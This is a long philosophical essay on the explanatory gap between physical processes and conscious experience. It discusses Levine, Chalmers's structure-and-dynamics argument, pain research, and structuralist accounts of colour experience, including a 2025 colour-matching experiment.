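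It can also be unclear what counts as water. Heavy water, for example, contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and we could agree to call it water or not without making a mistake about the liquid. We could also agree to call the aliens' state "pain", but that would not change whether they are suffering. People who disagree about whether crabs feel pain already face a milder version of this problem.

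Levine sees no way for a materialist to escape the argument except to deny or dissolve the intuition behind it. He thinks this would mean giving up more of our ordinary beliefs about feelings than most materialists want to.

### What Levine's later work changes

Ten years later, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine distinguished two meanings of the complaint that physical theories "leave out" feelings. It may mean that no physical description refers to feelings, or that physical descriptions refer to feelings but do not explain them. Levine holds that arguments from what we can imagine show only that physical descriptions fail to explain feelings. He says the same about Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has never seen red.

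Levine also gives a sharper test for the failure. We can imagine pain without C-fibres, and we can imagine C-fibres firing without pain. We can also easily imagine some other substance filling the lakes and quenching our thirst. But if the rest of chemistry stays the same, he argues, we cannot coherently imagine H₂O failing to behave like water.

Levine's example is boiling. Some of the fastest molecules near the surface of a liquid have enough energy to escape the attraction of their neighbours, and the vapour they form exerts a pressure that rises as the liquid warms. For H₂O at sea level, this pressure reaches that of the atmosphere at 100 °C. Bubbles of vapour can then grow inside the liquid and burst at the surface, which is boiling. Someone who has followed all the details cannot suppose that everything happened as described and the water did not boil. According to Levine, however much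 detail we have about neurons, we can still suppose that all of it happened and the person felt nothing.

In 1983 Levine said that Hempel's model of explanation, deduction from laws, was not enough for his purposes. He now says that it is on the right track, because a good explanation shows that the thing explained had to happen. This is close to what Broad said about the clock. Levine's view also requires him to explain what entitles us to move from chemists' equations to words like "water" and "colourless", which the equations do not contain.

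He answers that reduction has two stages. First we work out, largely by reflection, which causal role our concept describes. Then scientists discover what fills that role. On this view, we identify water with H₂O because H₂O accounts for the behaviour by which we recognize water. Finding H₂O in lakes would not be enough, since we would not identify it with water if it were in everything, as protons are. We have no such role to start from with the feel of pain, because we recognize the feeling by how it feels.

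Levine concedes that he has no theory of concepts that would support this. If everything we believe about water is part of our concept of it, the concept changes whenever chemists learn something about water, and it is hard to say they have explained what we were asking about. If only some of those beliefs are, someone has to say which, and Levine knows of no successful attempt.

### Can anyone deduce water?

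In 1999, Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued that nobody can deduce facts about water from microphysics by analysing the concept of water. If so, the fact that nobody can deduce pain would prove very little, because everyone agrees that water is physical and that chemists have explained it. Chalmers and Jackson replied in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001) that the deduction is possible in principle for water.

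No one has carried it out, and neither side says otherwise. To see what it would involve, imagine someone with unlimited powers of calculation who knows no particular facts about the world. She has the concept of water, but nothing we tell her contains the word "water".

1. We give her the truths of a finished physics, including the laws and the position, mass and motion of every particle.
2. She works out how matter behaves on a larger scale. She finds that one planet is largely covered in a liquid made of H₂O, which flows downhill, falls from clouds and boils at 100 °C at sea level. This step involves a great deal of arithmetic but no new vocabulary.
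3. We tell her what experiences people have, and she works out that this liquid looks clear and has hardly any taste.
4. We tell her which person she is and what time it is, so that she can find herself on the map.
5. Because she has the concept of water, she knows that if H₂O is the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes and falls as rain around here, then water is H₂O.
6. She concludes that water is H₂O, and therefore that water boils at 100 °C at sea level.

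Some of Block and Stalnaker's objections show only that she needs to know more. They point out that a woman who has just learned the physics of boiling H₂O cannot tell whether it applies to the stuff in her own kettle. Step 4 deals with this. They also imagine a world physically identical to ours in which a non-physical "ghost heat" plays the same role as the motion of molecules, so that there are two kinds of heat. Chalmers and Jackson rule out ghost heat by adding to the list a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what the other statements require.

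Step 5 is harder to defend. It seems to need a definition of water, and Block and Stalnaker show that each obvious definition fails in some imaginary case. Chalmers and Jackson agree that there may be no definition, but deny that she needs one. They draw a comparison with an example by Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones has no Ford, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but most readers judge that it isn't knowledge. Philosophers have searched for a definition of knowledge for decades and found counterexamples to every candidate, but readers can make this judgment without one. In the same way, someone who has the concept of water can recognize water from a full description.

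Block and Stalnaker doubt that judgements like these come from concepts alone. They argue that people who make them without doing experiments also rely on theories absorbed from science, such as the belief that the world is fairly simple. Chalmers and Jackson answer that our calculator would not need to start with that belief, since she could work out from the description whether the world is simple. They add that we can judge what would count as water even in a world that is far from simple, so the belief cannot be what justifies the judgement.

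The philosopher Thomas Polger is not satisfied. In *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, he notes that philosophers often shorten step 5 to "if H₂O is the waterish stuff around here, then water is H₂O", which sounds like a tautology only because "waterish" stands for a long physical description. He thinks the calculator may be using a tacit theory of what substances are, and Gettier's readers a tacit theory of knowledge. If so, the two cases are alike, but neither shows that concepts alone are enough. The dispute continues, and in 2019 Block published another reply to Jackson on a closely related question.

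Block, Stalnaker and Polger have made it doubtful that a good explanation always lets us deduce the thing explained from physics and concepts alone. I think water and pain still differ, because the difference does not depend on how we justify step 5. Someone who accepts steps 1 to 4 and still asks whether the stuff in the lakes is water can only be asking how to use a word, whereas someone who knows everything about the cook's nerves and asks whether the burn hurts is asking about the cook. Also, step 3 gives the calculator the facts about people's experiences, so even if the deduction works, it doesn't show how to deduce pain from physics.

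Papineau explains the contrast differently in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*. He attributes the impression of a gap entirely to an intuitive conviction that dualism is true, which persists even in people who have good evidence against it.

### What pain research explains

If Polger is right that theories help us get from H₂O to water, a better theory of the brain might help us get from neurons to pain. Polger and Sufka, a psychologist who studies pain, argue in *Closing the Gap on Pain* (2004) that this is already happening. They propose to describe the structure of pain and its mechanisms in equally close detail and show that the two fit.

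Pains differ in type, and so do the receptors that start them. Some respond to crushing, some to heat and some to chemicals such as the acid in lemon juice. Pains differ in intensity, and the activity of the nerve fibres rises along with people's ratings. The ratings follow a power law like Stevens's, with an exponent of 3.0 to 3.5. (Stevens's own figure for radiant heat was much lower, so the number depends heavily on the method.)

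Pains also change over time. When you stub your toe, you feel a sharp pain and then a dull, spreading one. Two kinds of fibre carry the signals. Impulses travel at roughly 5 to 30 metres per second in the Aδ fibres, which have an insulating sheath, and at about 1 metre per second in the C-fibres. The toe is a metre or so from the spinal cord, so the C-fibres' signal arrives most of a second later. The place where a pain seems to be corresponds to a place on a map of the body in the somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain's surface that also deals with touch.

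Even the unpleasantness of pain seems to have its own mechanism. In one experiment, people held a hand in painfully hot water while hypnotic suggestions changed how unpleasant the pain was but not how intense. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain, rose and fell with the unpleasantness. When other suggestions changed the intensity instead, activity changed most in the somatosensory cortex. A stroke had damaged that cortex in a 57-year-old man. When researchers fired a laser at his left hand, at three times the strength that hurt his foot, he could not say what the sensation was like or locate it exactly. He reported only a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and shoulder, which he wanted to avoid.

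These findings count against Levine's claim that nothing about the physical process fits the feeling. The fibres' speeds explain why the dull pain comes after the sharp one, and the opposite order would not have fitted them equally well. So pain research narrows the gap in explaining what pain feels like. But it best explains how pains differ in strength, place and timing. Itches also vary in strength and place, so matching these features to the physical process does not explain why it hurts rather than itches.

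Polger and Sufka's account of allodynia, a condition in which a light touch hurts, shows how explanations of pain work. After a long injury, some of the fibres that normally carry touch begin to release different chemicals in the spinal cord, which excite the cells that carry pain signals. This explains well why a touch now hurts, if we assume that activity in the pain system hurts.

Polger and Sufka would not accept that proviso as a gap. They say we are puzzled about why there is any feeling because we can ask why there is this particular feeling for every sensation and every brain process. If that were the whole puzzle, explaining each feeling in turn would leave nothing to explain. But each of their explanations starts with someone who is in pain and matches a kind of pain to a process. A complete set of them would amount to the table that matches brain states with feelings, which leaves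 open why any feelings exist.

Polger and Sufka have a better reply, which compares neuroscience with chemistry. Someone who accepts the atomic theory might wonder which element gold is, but could not sensibly wonder whether it is an element at all. A general theory of the brain might one day make it just as odd to ask whether the processes in the cook's brain feel like anything. Polger and Sufka admit that neuroscientists do not yet have such a theory, and they attribute the remaining mystery to this lack. But chemists needed the atomic theory to explain why substances behave and combine as they do. A theory that explained only how neurons behave and combine would leave Levine's question unanswered.

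## Whether physics describes only structure and change

Levine traced the explanatory gap to our concept of pain, which includes more than a causal role. Chalmers adds a claim about physics. He thinks that all physical descriptions are of one kind, and that no amount of them adds up to a description of a feeling. Philosophers call his reasoning the structure and dynamics argument:

1. Every physical truth is a structural truth, meaning one about how things are arranged and related in space and time, and how this changes by law.
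2. From structural truths, one can deduce only further structural truths.
3. Truths about feelings are not structural truths.

Therefore nobody can deduce truths about feelings from physical truths.

"Deduce" means working something out by reasoning alone, with as much time and calculating power as Broad's archangel has. If the argument is sound, it explains why the archangel cannot work out the smell of ammonia, why Mary cannot work out what red looks like, and why zombies seem conceivable.

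Many physicalists hold that pain is a brain process although nobody can deduce that it is, and they can accept every line of the argument. The philosopher Andrei Mărăşoiu points out in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited* (2020) that the argument threatens mainly physicalists who expect a finished science to make that deduction possible. Many others reject the claim that feelings are not structural, which is a large dispute of its own. The argument's claims about physics and deduction can be tested without settling what feelings are.

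### What physicists know about mass

Suppose the pan on the cook's stove has a mass of 2 kilograms. A push of 4 newtons accelerates it at 2 metres per second squared, and the Earth pulls it down with a force of about 20 newtons. For a physicist, having a mass of 2 kilograms means behaving in these ways. If we ask what makes the pan behave this way, the physicist can describe its atoms, and then the electrons and quarks in them, but will also specify their masses by how they behave.

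Even the unit works like this. Until 2019 a kilogram was the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris. Metrologists now fix it through Planck's constant, and one instrument they use is the Kibble balance. A current I in a coil inside a magnetic field holds an object up against gravity. The operator then moves the coil through the field at a speed v and measures the voltage U that this produces. The object's mass is

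m = UI / gv

where g is the acceleration of a falling body. Everything on the right-hand side is another quantity that physicists specify by what it does.

Physicists attribute an electron's mass to the Higgs field, which fills all of space. They describe the connection with a number, about 0.000003, for how strongly the electron's field and the Higgs field affect each other. This explains one fact about what electrons do by a deeper fact of the same kind, so it leaves open what mass itself is.

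The philosopher Alyssa Ney objects that physicists also specify what kind of mathematics suits a property. For example, mass ranges from zero upwards, while electric charge can be positive or negative. This is a good objection to the view that physicists describe only causes and effects, but it doesn't work against Chalmers, who counts a quantity's mathematical form as part of structure.

Physics is unfinished, so perhaps a later theory will describe more than structure and change. Chalmers replies that relativity and quantum mechanics overturned older ideas about space, time and matter, but still described only new structures and new laws for how they change. Physicists introduce new properties to explain things they have already described as arrangements and motions, and more structure always seems to be enough for that. He allows that physicists might one day include consciousness itself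 in their theories, but then they would be assuming feelings instead of explaining them. They might also find a way to describe what mass is in itself. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar takes seriously the possibility that an ideal physics would differ in kind from ours. Nobody can yet say what such a physics would look like, but that is weak evidence that there could not be one.

### A world with two states

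In 1970 the British mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, which shows what a purely structural description leaves out. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each of which is either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. If exactly three of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it is off at the next step.

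These rules are the complete physics of Life. Given a starting pattern, anyone can work out every later one. A five-cell pattern called a glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Other patterns emit a steady stream of gliders, in which a glider can serve as a 1 and a gap as a 0. Two gliders that collide in the right way destroy each other, so one stream can switch another off. Conway and others showed that such parts are enough to build a general-purpose computer. The British programmer Paul Rendell built a simple computer in Life for one particular task in 2000, and a general-purpose one in 2010.

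The rules of the Game of Life do not mention gliders or computers, but we can deduce both from the rules. We cannot deduce what "on" is, because the rules are the same whatever "on" is. Conway played with counters on a Go board, so for him it was the presence of a counter. On a screen it is a lit pixel, and in a stadium it could be a spectator standing up. On Chalmers's view, physicists are like someone who knows the rules of Life and the position of every cell, but nothing else about the cells.

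Functionalists, who identify a mental state with its causal role, can accept all of this and deny that it matters. A glider can consist of pixels or spectators, and a computer made of gliders really computes. Enthusiasts have built large patterns that behave exactly like single cells of Life. For a giant cell, being "on" is nothing like what it is for the cells that compose it, yet gliders made of giant cells are still gliders. If pain is also a matter of organization, then a pattern with the organization of the cook's nervous system would be in pain, whatever "on" might be.

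So the rules leave out what "on" is, but this doesn't show that they leave out anything relevant to feeling. A pain still differs from a glider, though. Someone who has followed the glider's five cells through their four steps can't sensibly wonder whether there is a glider on the board, but someone who has followed every cell of the pattern that copies the cook can still wonder whether anything hurts. The functionalist has to show that this second question makes no more sense than the first.

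### What follows from structure

The Game of Life also illustrates the claim that structure entails only structure. Everything we can deduce about a Life pattern concerns which cells are on and when. Chalmers argues that the great successes of science work the same way. The chemistry that follows from physics, and the biology that follows from chemistry, describe more complicated arrangements and behavior.

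To deduce that something is alive, for example, we must know what being alive requires, such as growing, reproducing and using energy. These are ways of functioning, so we can deduce from facts about molecules that a thing does them. Chalmers says that any deduction needs a "conceptual hook" of this sort, and that our concept of feeling supplies none.

One way around this might be to deduce representation from physics, and then feeling from representation. Activity in the cook's brain, for example, represents the stove as hot. Chalmers answers that this argument would have to use "represents" in two different senses. If it means that the activity normally results from heat and guides the hand away, we can deduce representation from physical facts, but we can't deduce feeling from representation. If it means that the stove feels hot to the cook, representation does involve feeling, but we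 can no longer deduce it from physics.

As stated, though, the premise is false for a trivial reason. From "the cook's hand moved" anyone can deduce "the cook's hand moved or the cook is in pain", which is partly about pain. Stoljar notes this in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?* and sets it aside. The argument needs only a narrower premise, that structural truths never entail that a feeling exists.

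### Relations, shapes and hidden natures

Stoljar's serious objections concern the word "structural". The obvious definition is that a truth is structural if it is about relations between things, such as distance or attraction. On this definition, structural truths can entail truths of another kind. For example, if three points lie 3, 4 and 5 centimetres apart, they are the corners of a right-angled triangle with an area of 6 square centimetres, because 3² + 4² = 5². Being triangular is a property the triangle has in itself, but we can deduce it from the distances alone. Physicists describe plenty of shapes, so the definition also implies that not all physical truths are structural. And it counts some truths about feelings as structural, such as that this pain is worse than that one.

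Torin Alter, who has defended the argument at length, replies that truths about feelings are not solely about relations. For example, the truth that one pain is worse than another is also about pain. Stoljar answers that the truth that the Earth is heavier than the Moon is, in the same way, also about the physical world. Alter's distinction would then not separate the two truths.

Derk Pereboom has a better definition, which uses Leibniz's idea that a body's size and shape come from relations among its parts and so are not wholly its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* explains that an intrinsic property is relatively intrinsic if a thing has it because of its own relations or those of its parts, and absolutely intrinsic otherwise. Pereboom counts both relations and relatively intrinsic properties as structural. The triangle is then not a problem, because its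 shape depends entirely on the distances between its points and so counts as structural.

Electrons are a harder test, since physicists know of no parts inside them. If an electron has no parts, its mass cannot depend on relations among them. So if its mass is intrinsic, it seems to be absolutely intrinsic, and physicists would then be describing more than structure. A defender of the argument can reply that physicists describe only how the electron responds to forces and fields, and leave open what makes it respond that way. This is plausible, but it rests on the earlier claim about mass, which Pereboom's definition does not support.

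Stoljar mostly objects to a different step in Pereboom's version. He imagines feeling as if he is touching velvet. This feeling may be an absolutely intrinsic property, or it may depend on relations among parts of him that he is not aware of. He thinks the question is open, but the argument requires a definite answer.

Pereboom gave two reasons for the answer he needs. The first is that introspection reveals a feeling's whole nature, and that this nature is simple. Stoljar replies that we may learn through introspection how velvet feels, but not that the feeling has no hidden constituents. Pereboom has since told Stoljar that this argument is not his considered view. The second reason is that we can conceive of all the relational facts holding without the feeling. Stoljar answers that if the feeling does depend on relations, we cannot really conceive of this, even if we seem to. That is a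 fair reply to someone who finds the matter obvious, but it is less persuasive against someone like Levine, who examines in detail what the relations could explain and finds that they do not explain the feeling.

### Ramsey sentences

Chalmers himself prefers to define structural truths by the words needed to state them. His definition relies on a technique that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey devised in 1929 for restating a theory without its special vocabulary. Take a small theory of electric charge. Two positive things push each other apart, two negative things push each other apart, and a positive thing and a negative thing pull each other together. To get the Ramsey sentence, we replace "positive" and "negative" with variables and say that there are properties to fit them:

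There are two properties, X and Y, such that two things with X repel each other, two things with Y repel each other, and a thing with X and a thing with Y attract each other.

The words "positive" and "negative" are gone, but everything the theory implies about pushing and pulling still follows. If we swap X and Y, the sentence stays the same, so nobody could learn from it which property is the positive one. We could add that some things with Y are particles 1,836 times lighter than some things with X, but "lighter" is also a word of the theory, so we would have to replace it in the same way.

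Chalmers defines a truth as structural if it is equivalent to a Ramsey sentence whose remaining words all concern space and time, laws of nature, or mathematics and logic. The properties it describes may have any inner nature, and the sentence will still be structural. Whether a truth counts as structural therefore depends largely on which words we keep.

### How little pure structure fixes

A description of the world in purely mathematical and logical terms tells us only how many things there are. Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, pointed this out in 1928 in a criticism of Russell, who had written that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose somebody tells us that the world contains four things and a relation R, and that R links the first thing to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth. Any four things fit this description, because in logic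 any list of pairs counts as a relation. If the four things are a kettle, a goat, the Moon and a shoe, R can be the list of pairs kettle and goat, goat and Moon, Moon and shoe. The same method works for a structure of any complexity. We give each thing a place in the structure and let R hold between two things whenever their places are linked. Russell wrote to Newman conceding the point.

Adding laws of nature helps, because no law links kettles to goats, but Stoljar thinks it does not help enough. He imagines someone who knows every truth of the following form about the universe before there was life: one object has one property, another object has another, and the two properties go together by law. He says this person could not learn from these truths that a volcano erupted at a certain place and time. That the volcano erupted is clearly a physical truth, so not all physical truths are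 structural in this sense.

Chalmers, in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, replies that many philosophers of physics now believe that physical truths do come down to truths like these. The Game of Life suggests how they could be right. We could describe its grid as a collection of things, each standing in some unnamed relation to eight others, and a patient person could still find the gliders. A volcano might be a vast pattern that the archangel could find in the same way. However, a computer simulation with the same pattern of causes would also fit the description, and most people would say that a simulated eruption is not an eruption. If they are right, pain is not unusual, because structure does not settle whether there are volcanoes either.

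### What "space" means

Keeping the words for space and time would make it much easier to find the volcano, but we must then say what they mean. Chalmers has suggested that our ordinary spatial words refer to whatever normally causes our spatial experiences. The idea is attractive partly because it makes it hard for us to be completely wrong about the world around us, but Stoljar saw that it creates a problem for the argument. If the volcano is ten kilometres from a lake, then something has the property that normally causes experiences of that distance. So there are experiences, and we have deduced a truth about feeling from a truth about rocks. In a later article, *Chalmers v Chalmers*, Stoljar argues that Chalmers's views conflict here, and that the best way to resolve the conflict is a materialism on which the gap can in principle be closed.

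Luke Roelofs (2018), in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, thinks the deduction depends on a trick. Suppose a certain mushroom normally causes a peculiar human experience. The same mushroom could grow in a possible world where humans never evolved and nobody has that experience. Similarly, a world could contain whatever causes spatial experiences here without containing anyone to have them. To deduce that the other world contains experiences, we need the extra premise that things there cause what they normally cause here. That premise seems structural because it contains no words for feelings.

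Roelofs objects to premises that compare one world with another, because they can be used to prove something absurd. Everyone agrees that nobody can deduce facts about biology or ethics from facts about shapes. But suppose that one shape belongs, in our world, mostly to happy tortoises with a right not to be harmed, and that we name it "the T-shape" for that reason. Suppose also that in some other world the T-shape belongs to whatever it mostly belongs to here. This seems to be a fact about shapes, yet we can deduce from it that the other world contains happy tortoises with rights. Roelofs concludes that claims about what follows from what should exclude premises that compare worlds. With that restriction, truths about space in a world no longer entail that anyone there feels anything. The restriction is reasonable, because anyone who wants to show that facts about one subject don't entail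 facts about another would need it.

Chalmers now says that the role space plays in physics also helps to fix what the word "space" refers to, so there can be space in a world of zombies. He also distinguishes the concept of mass that people had before science, which may involve how heavy things feel, from the concept that physicists use. He calls the property that plays the role of mass in the laws of physics mass*. The two concepts differ but pick out the same property, because what makes a pan feel heavy also makes it hard to accelerate. Physicalism is a claim about the world as physicists describe it, so he runs the argument with mass* and similar concepts of space and time. The definitions of these concepts don't mention experience, so no truths about experience follow from them by definition alone. He adds that the argument needs only one truth about feelings that nobody can deduce,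 such as that a certain dog is conscious, and the meaning of our spatial words doesn't depend on that dog's experience.

These replies deal with the charge of contradiction. They also commit Chalmers to the view that mass* and the rest, described without reference to experience, are enough for volcanoes to exist.

### Bowls of cherries

Mărăşoiu makes a related complaint. He says "A bowl of cherries is on the table" is a physical truth that nobody can translate without loss into the language of particles and fields, so not all physical truths are structural. If being non-structural proved that feelings are something extra, it would also prove that bowls of cherries are something over and above their particles, a view Alter calls "cherry-bowl dualism". To the reply that we could specify the volume the cherries fill and everything in it, Mărăşoiu answers that no human could finish specifying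 all this.

That answer is weak, since the archangel is not mortal and the argument is about what one could deduce in principle. It is also enough for the argument if the truth about the cherries follows from structural truths, without a translation. Chalmers and Jackson think truths about water follow in this way from a full description of the world, although their description includes facts about people's experiences. Mărăşoiu would be right if the truth about the cherries could not be deduced even in principle, and Block, Stalnaker and Polger have given reasons to doubt that it could.

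Alter and Pereboom think the argument doesn't need the claim that all physical truths are structural. It can start from only the structural ones and conclude that nobody can deduce feelings from them. Truths about bowls of cherries, and even a future physics of inner natures, would then be no objection. But the conclusion would no longer cover all of physics. It would refute only those who think that structure explains feeling, though that includes most physicalists who expect an explanation.

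### If structure is all there is

Some philosophers and physicists think physics describes only structure because there is nothing else to describe. James Ladyman and Don Ross defend a version of this view in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). Part of the case comes from quantum mechanics. If two electrons swap places, every prediction stays the same, and physicists do not count the result as a new state. This is easier to explain if the relations between electrons are more basic than the electrons themselves. But electrons could still have inner natures, because if they all had the same one, swapping two of them would also make no difference.

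The physicist Max Tegmark goes further, claiming that the physical world is a mathematical structure. He reasons that if the world exists independently of us, a complete description of it should not depend on human words, and that only mathematics meets that condition. He sees no difference between a structure and a thing that the structure describes completely. He also accepts the consequence that every other mathematical structure exists in the same way. Most people think there must be a difference between a possible universe and a real one, and Newman's example of the kettle and the goat shows how little a mathematical description determines on its own.

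A structure-only view doesn't by itself help a physicalist explain feelings. It makes the first premise of Chalmers's argument true without exception, and removes any inner natures that might have helped account for them. Chalmers observes that the less there is to the physical world, the more plausible dualism becomes, and that Galileo's followers often held both views. To avoid dualism, people who hold the structure-only view must say that feelings are structures too. Tegmark does, describing consciousness as how information feels when something processes it in certain complex ways, but this leaves the word "feels" unexplained.

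### Veit's dilemma

Goff and the philosopher Walter Veit have also discussed the argument in an exchange for a wider public. In *Will Science Ever Explain Consciousness?*, Goff argues that physical scientists explain what things do, such as why ice is rigid and water flows, which they explain by the strength of the bonds between molecules. He thinks the question of why someone feels pain is not about what anything does, so expecting a physical explanation of feeling is a category mistake, like expecting telescopes to be useful in pure mathematics.

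In *My Debate With Philip Goff*, Veit (2026) presents Goff with a dilemma. If scientists never explain the inner nature of anything, then they haven't really explained things that are not conscious either. If they sometimes do, then nothing prevents them from explaining consciousness.

Goff has already accepted part of the first option. *Do Electrons Dream of Electric Sheep?*, his London School of Economics blog post, uses the name "austerity thesis" for the claim that physicists can predict how matter behaves but tell us nothing about what it is in itself. He can still say that they have explained why water freezes, because freezing is something water does. They have also discovered what water consists of, without discovering what hydrogen and oxygen are in themselves. So the dilemma does not show that Goff must deny the achievements of chemistry.

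It does weaken one way of arguing for Goff's view. If physicists are equally ignorant of the inner nature of everything, their ignorance of the brain's inner nature does not make feelings special. Goff also needs the claim that we already know something about a feeling besides what it does, and he has no similar knowledge of water. When Veit asked in the comments how he would answer the dilemma, Goff said he would try to look at Veit's longer essay, and pressed this point by asking whether a neuroscientist blind from birth could know what it is like to see red.

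Veit replied that a blind neuroscientist could learn something about what it is like to see colour. He thinks that Donald Griffin, a zoologist who helped discover that bats navigate by echoes, understood what it is like to be a bat much better than most of us do. Goff agreed that a blind neuroscientist could learn a lot about the structure of colour experience, such as that orange looks more like red than like green, but not what red itself looks like. Veit can answer that what red looks like is just more structure, if it is fixed by how red resembles and differs from everything else a person can experience.

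## Whether feelings are themselves a kind of structure

If red's resemblances to other colours fix what red looks like, as Veit could say, then some truths about feelings are structural, and the third premise of Chalmers's argument, that none are, is false. Philosophers who hold this view are called structuralists. They accept that people have feelings, but think each feeling is what it is because of its relations to other feelings, much as north is what it is because of its relations to the other directions. They have worked mostly on colour, where psychologists have measured the relations in detail.

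### Placing colours by similarity

Suppose people rate how different some colours look, and say that red and orange differ by 3, orange and yellow by 3, and red and yellow by 6. A psychologist can represent these ratings by placing the colours in a row with orange in the middle. If red and yellow differ by only 5, no row fits the ratings, and the colours have to form a triangle. With more colours, even a flat surface may not be enough. The result is a quality space, in which each point stands for a possible experience and the distance between two points stands for how different the experiences are.

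Colour needs three dimensions. Hue is position around a circle. The wavelengths of visible light run in a line from red to violet, but violet looks somewhat like red, so in the quality space the ends of the line curve towards each other. Purples, which no single wavelength produces, fill the gap. Saturation, or vividness, is distance from a grey centre. Brightness runs from black at the bottom to white at the top.

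A widely used version of this space, called CIELAB, gives each colour a number L for lightness, a number a for how red or green it is, and a number b for how yellow or blue it is. The distance between two colours is

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

where each Δ is the difference between the two colours in that number. Two paints that differ by 2, 1 and 2 are therefore 3 units apart, slightly more than the 2.3 or so that an average viewer can just detect.

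### An experience as a place

The philosopher Holger Lyre (2022) claims in *Neurophenomenal structuralism* that an experience's place in its quality space completely determines which experience it is. He quotes the philosopher Austen Clark, for whom "orange" could at best mean something like a reddish yellow, as similar to red as to yellow and complementary to turquoise. On this view, that description leaves out no further orange quality.

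Lyre also claims that the brain mirrors the quality space. Whenever brain states stand in a certain relation, the corresponding experiences stand in a corresponding relation. Several brain states may correspond to the same experience, so two people's brains can differ in detail while their experiences match.

A brain could come to mirror the similarities between colours in steps. Three kinds of cone cell in the eye respond to different ranges of wavelength. Other nerve cells compare the cones' signals and so measure how red or green, how blue or yellow, and how light or dark a stimulus is. Connections in the cortex may then develop so that similar colours produce similar patterns of activity. Lyre cites a 2009 brain-scanning study in which Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger found that activity in V4, a visual area of the cortex, reproduced the order of colours around the colour circle. Activity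 in V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, also differed from colour to colour, but its pattern did not follow that order.

Lyre doubts that colour experiences could have natures of their own, because he does not see how unrelated natures could account for the similarities between colours. This is a weak argument. Each rod has its own length, and those lengths explain why a 3-centimetre rod is more like a 4-centimetre rod than a 10-centimetre one. Similarly, the natures of red and orange might explain why they look alike.

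His view makes the surprising prediction that people with red-green colour blindness differ from other people in all their colour experiences, including those of blue and yellow. If an experience's place in the whole space determines what it is, a change in one part of the space should affect the rest.

### Matching ninety-three colours without labels

An online experiment by Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, bears on this prediction. The researchers asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, most of them probably red-green colour-blind, to rate how different the two colours in a pair looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Nobody rated more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of groups of 128 people and built a quality space for each group.

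They then tried to fit one group's space onto another's without telling the computer which point was which colour. If people simply assume that one group's red corresponds to another group's red, they cannot test whether it does. Apart from a smoothing term, the computer looked for the matching Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

Here D_ij is the distance between colours i and j in the first group's space, D′_kl is the distance between colours k and l in the second group's, and Γ_ik is the weight with which the computer matches colour i to colour k. The sum is small when colours that are far apart in one space match colours that are equally far apart in the other. The researchers checked only afterwards how often the computer had matched a colour to itself. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups and averaged the results.

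| Groups compared | Same colour was the best match | Same colour was in the best three | Same colour was in the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

People with typical colour vision therefore share a pattern of similarities between colours so distinctive that a computer can usually find a colour's near neighbourhood from the pattern alone. People with atypical colour vision share a different pattern. When the computer tried to match colours between typical and atypical groups, it failed for nearly all of them, as Lyre's prediction would suggest. But the two patterns are similar overall, with a correlation of 0.66 between their distances from colour to colour. Kawakita and colleagues think the matching probably failed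 because of a local difference, since reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people, so the result does not show that blue looks different to them.

The experiment also compares only groups, so a few people with very unusual colour experiences would not show up in the average. The researchers estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

### Swapping the colours

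Locke imagined that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another. Both men would call the violet "blue" and the marigold "yellow", and neither could ever discover the difference. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum.

If the space of colours were symmetrical, everyone's hues could be changed without altering the differences between them. Suppose that hues formed a perfect circle, so that the difference between two of them depended only on the angle between them. Turning everyone's hues through 180 degrees would leave all these angles the same, because (θ₁ + 180) − (θ₂ + 180) = θ₁ − θ₂, so no similarity ratings could reveal the change.

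An automorphism is a rearrangement of a space that leaves all its relations as they were. Kleiner (2024) points out in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* that relations can single out every experience only if the space has no automorphism except the one that leaves everything in place. Most of the spaces that physicists and mathematicians use have others. Kleiner therefore distinguishes the use of mathematical spaces to describe experiences from the structuralist claim that relations settle everything about experiences. Dualists and physicalists can both use a color space such as CIELAB, because using it doesn't commit them to a view of what experiences are.

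Structuralists reply to the inverted spectrum that the space of colours is lopsided. People can distinguish more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue. A lemon is both very light and very vivid, but no blue is both. If lemons produced experiences of blue in someone, that person would see and rate them as either paler or darker than the rest of us do. The experiment by Kawakita and colleagues supports this reply. If the space were perfectly round, the computer would have matched red with green as easily as red with red.

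Lyre adds that colours are connected with the other senses. For example, dark surfaces get hotter in the sun, so he thinks swapping dark and light would cause conflicts. This argument is less convincing, since we seem to learn that connection. Someone with inverted colours from birth would learn the opposite one and notice nothing odd.

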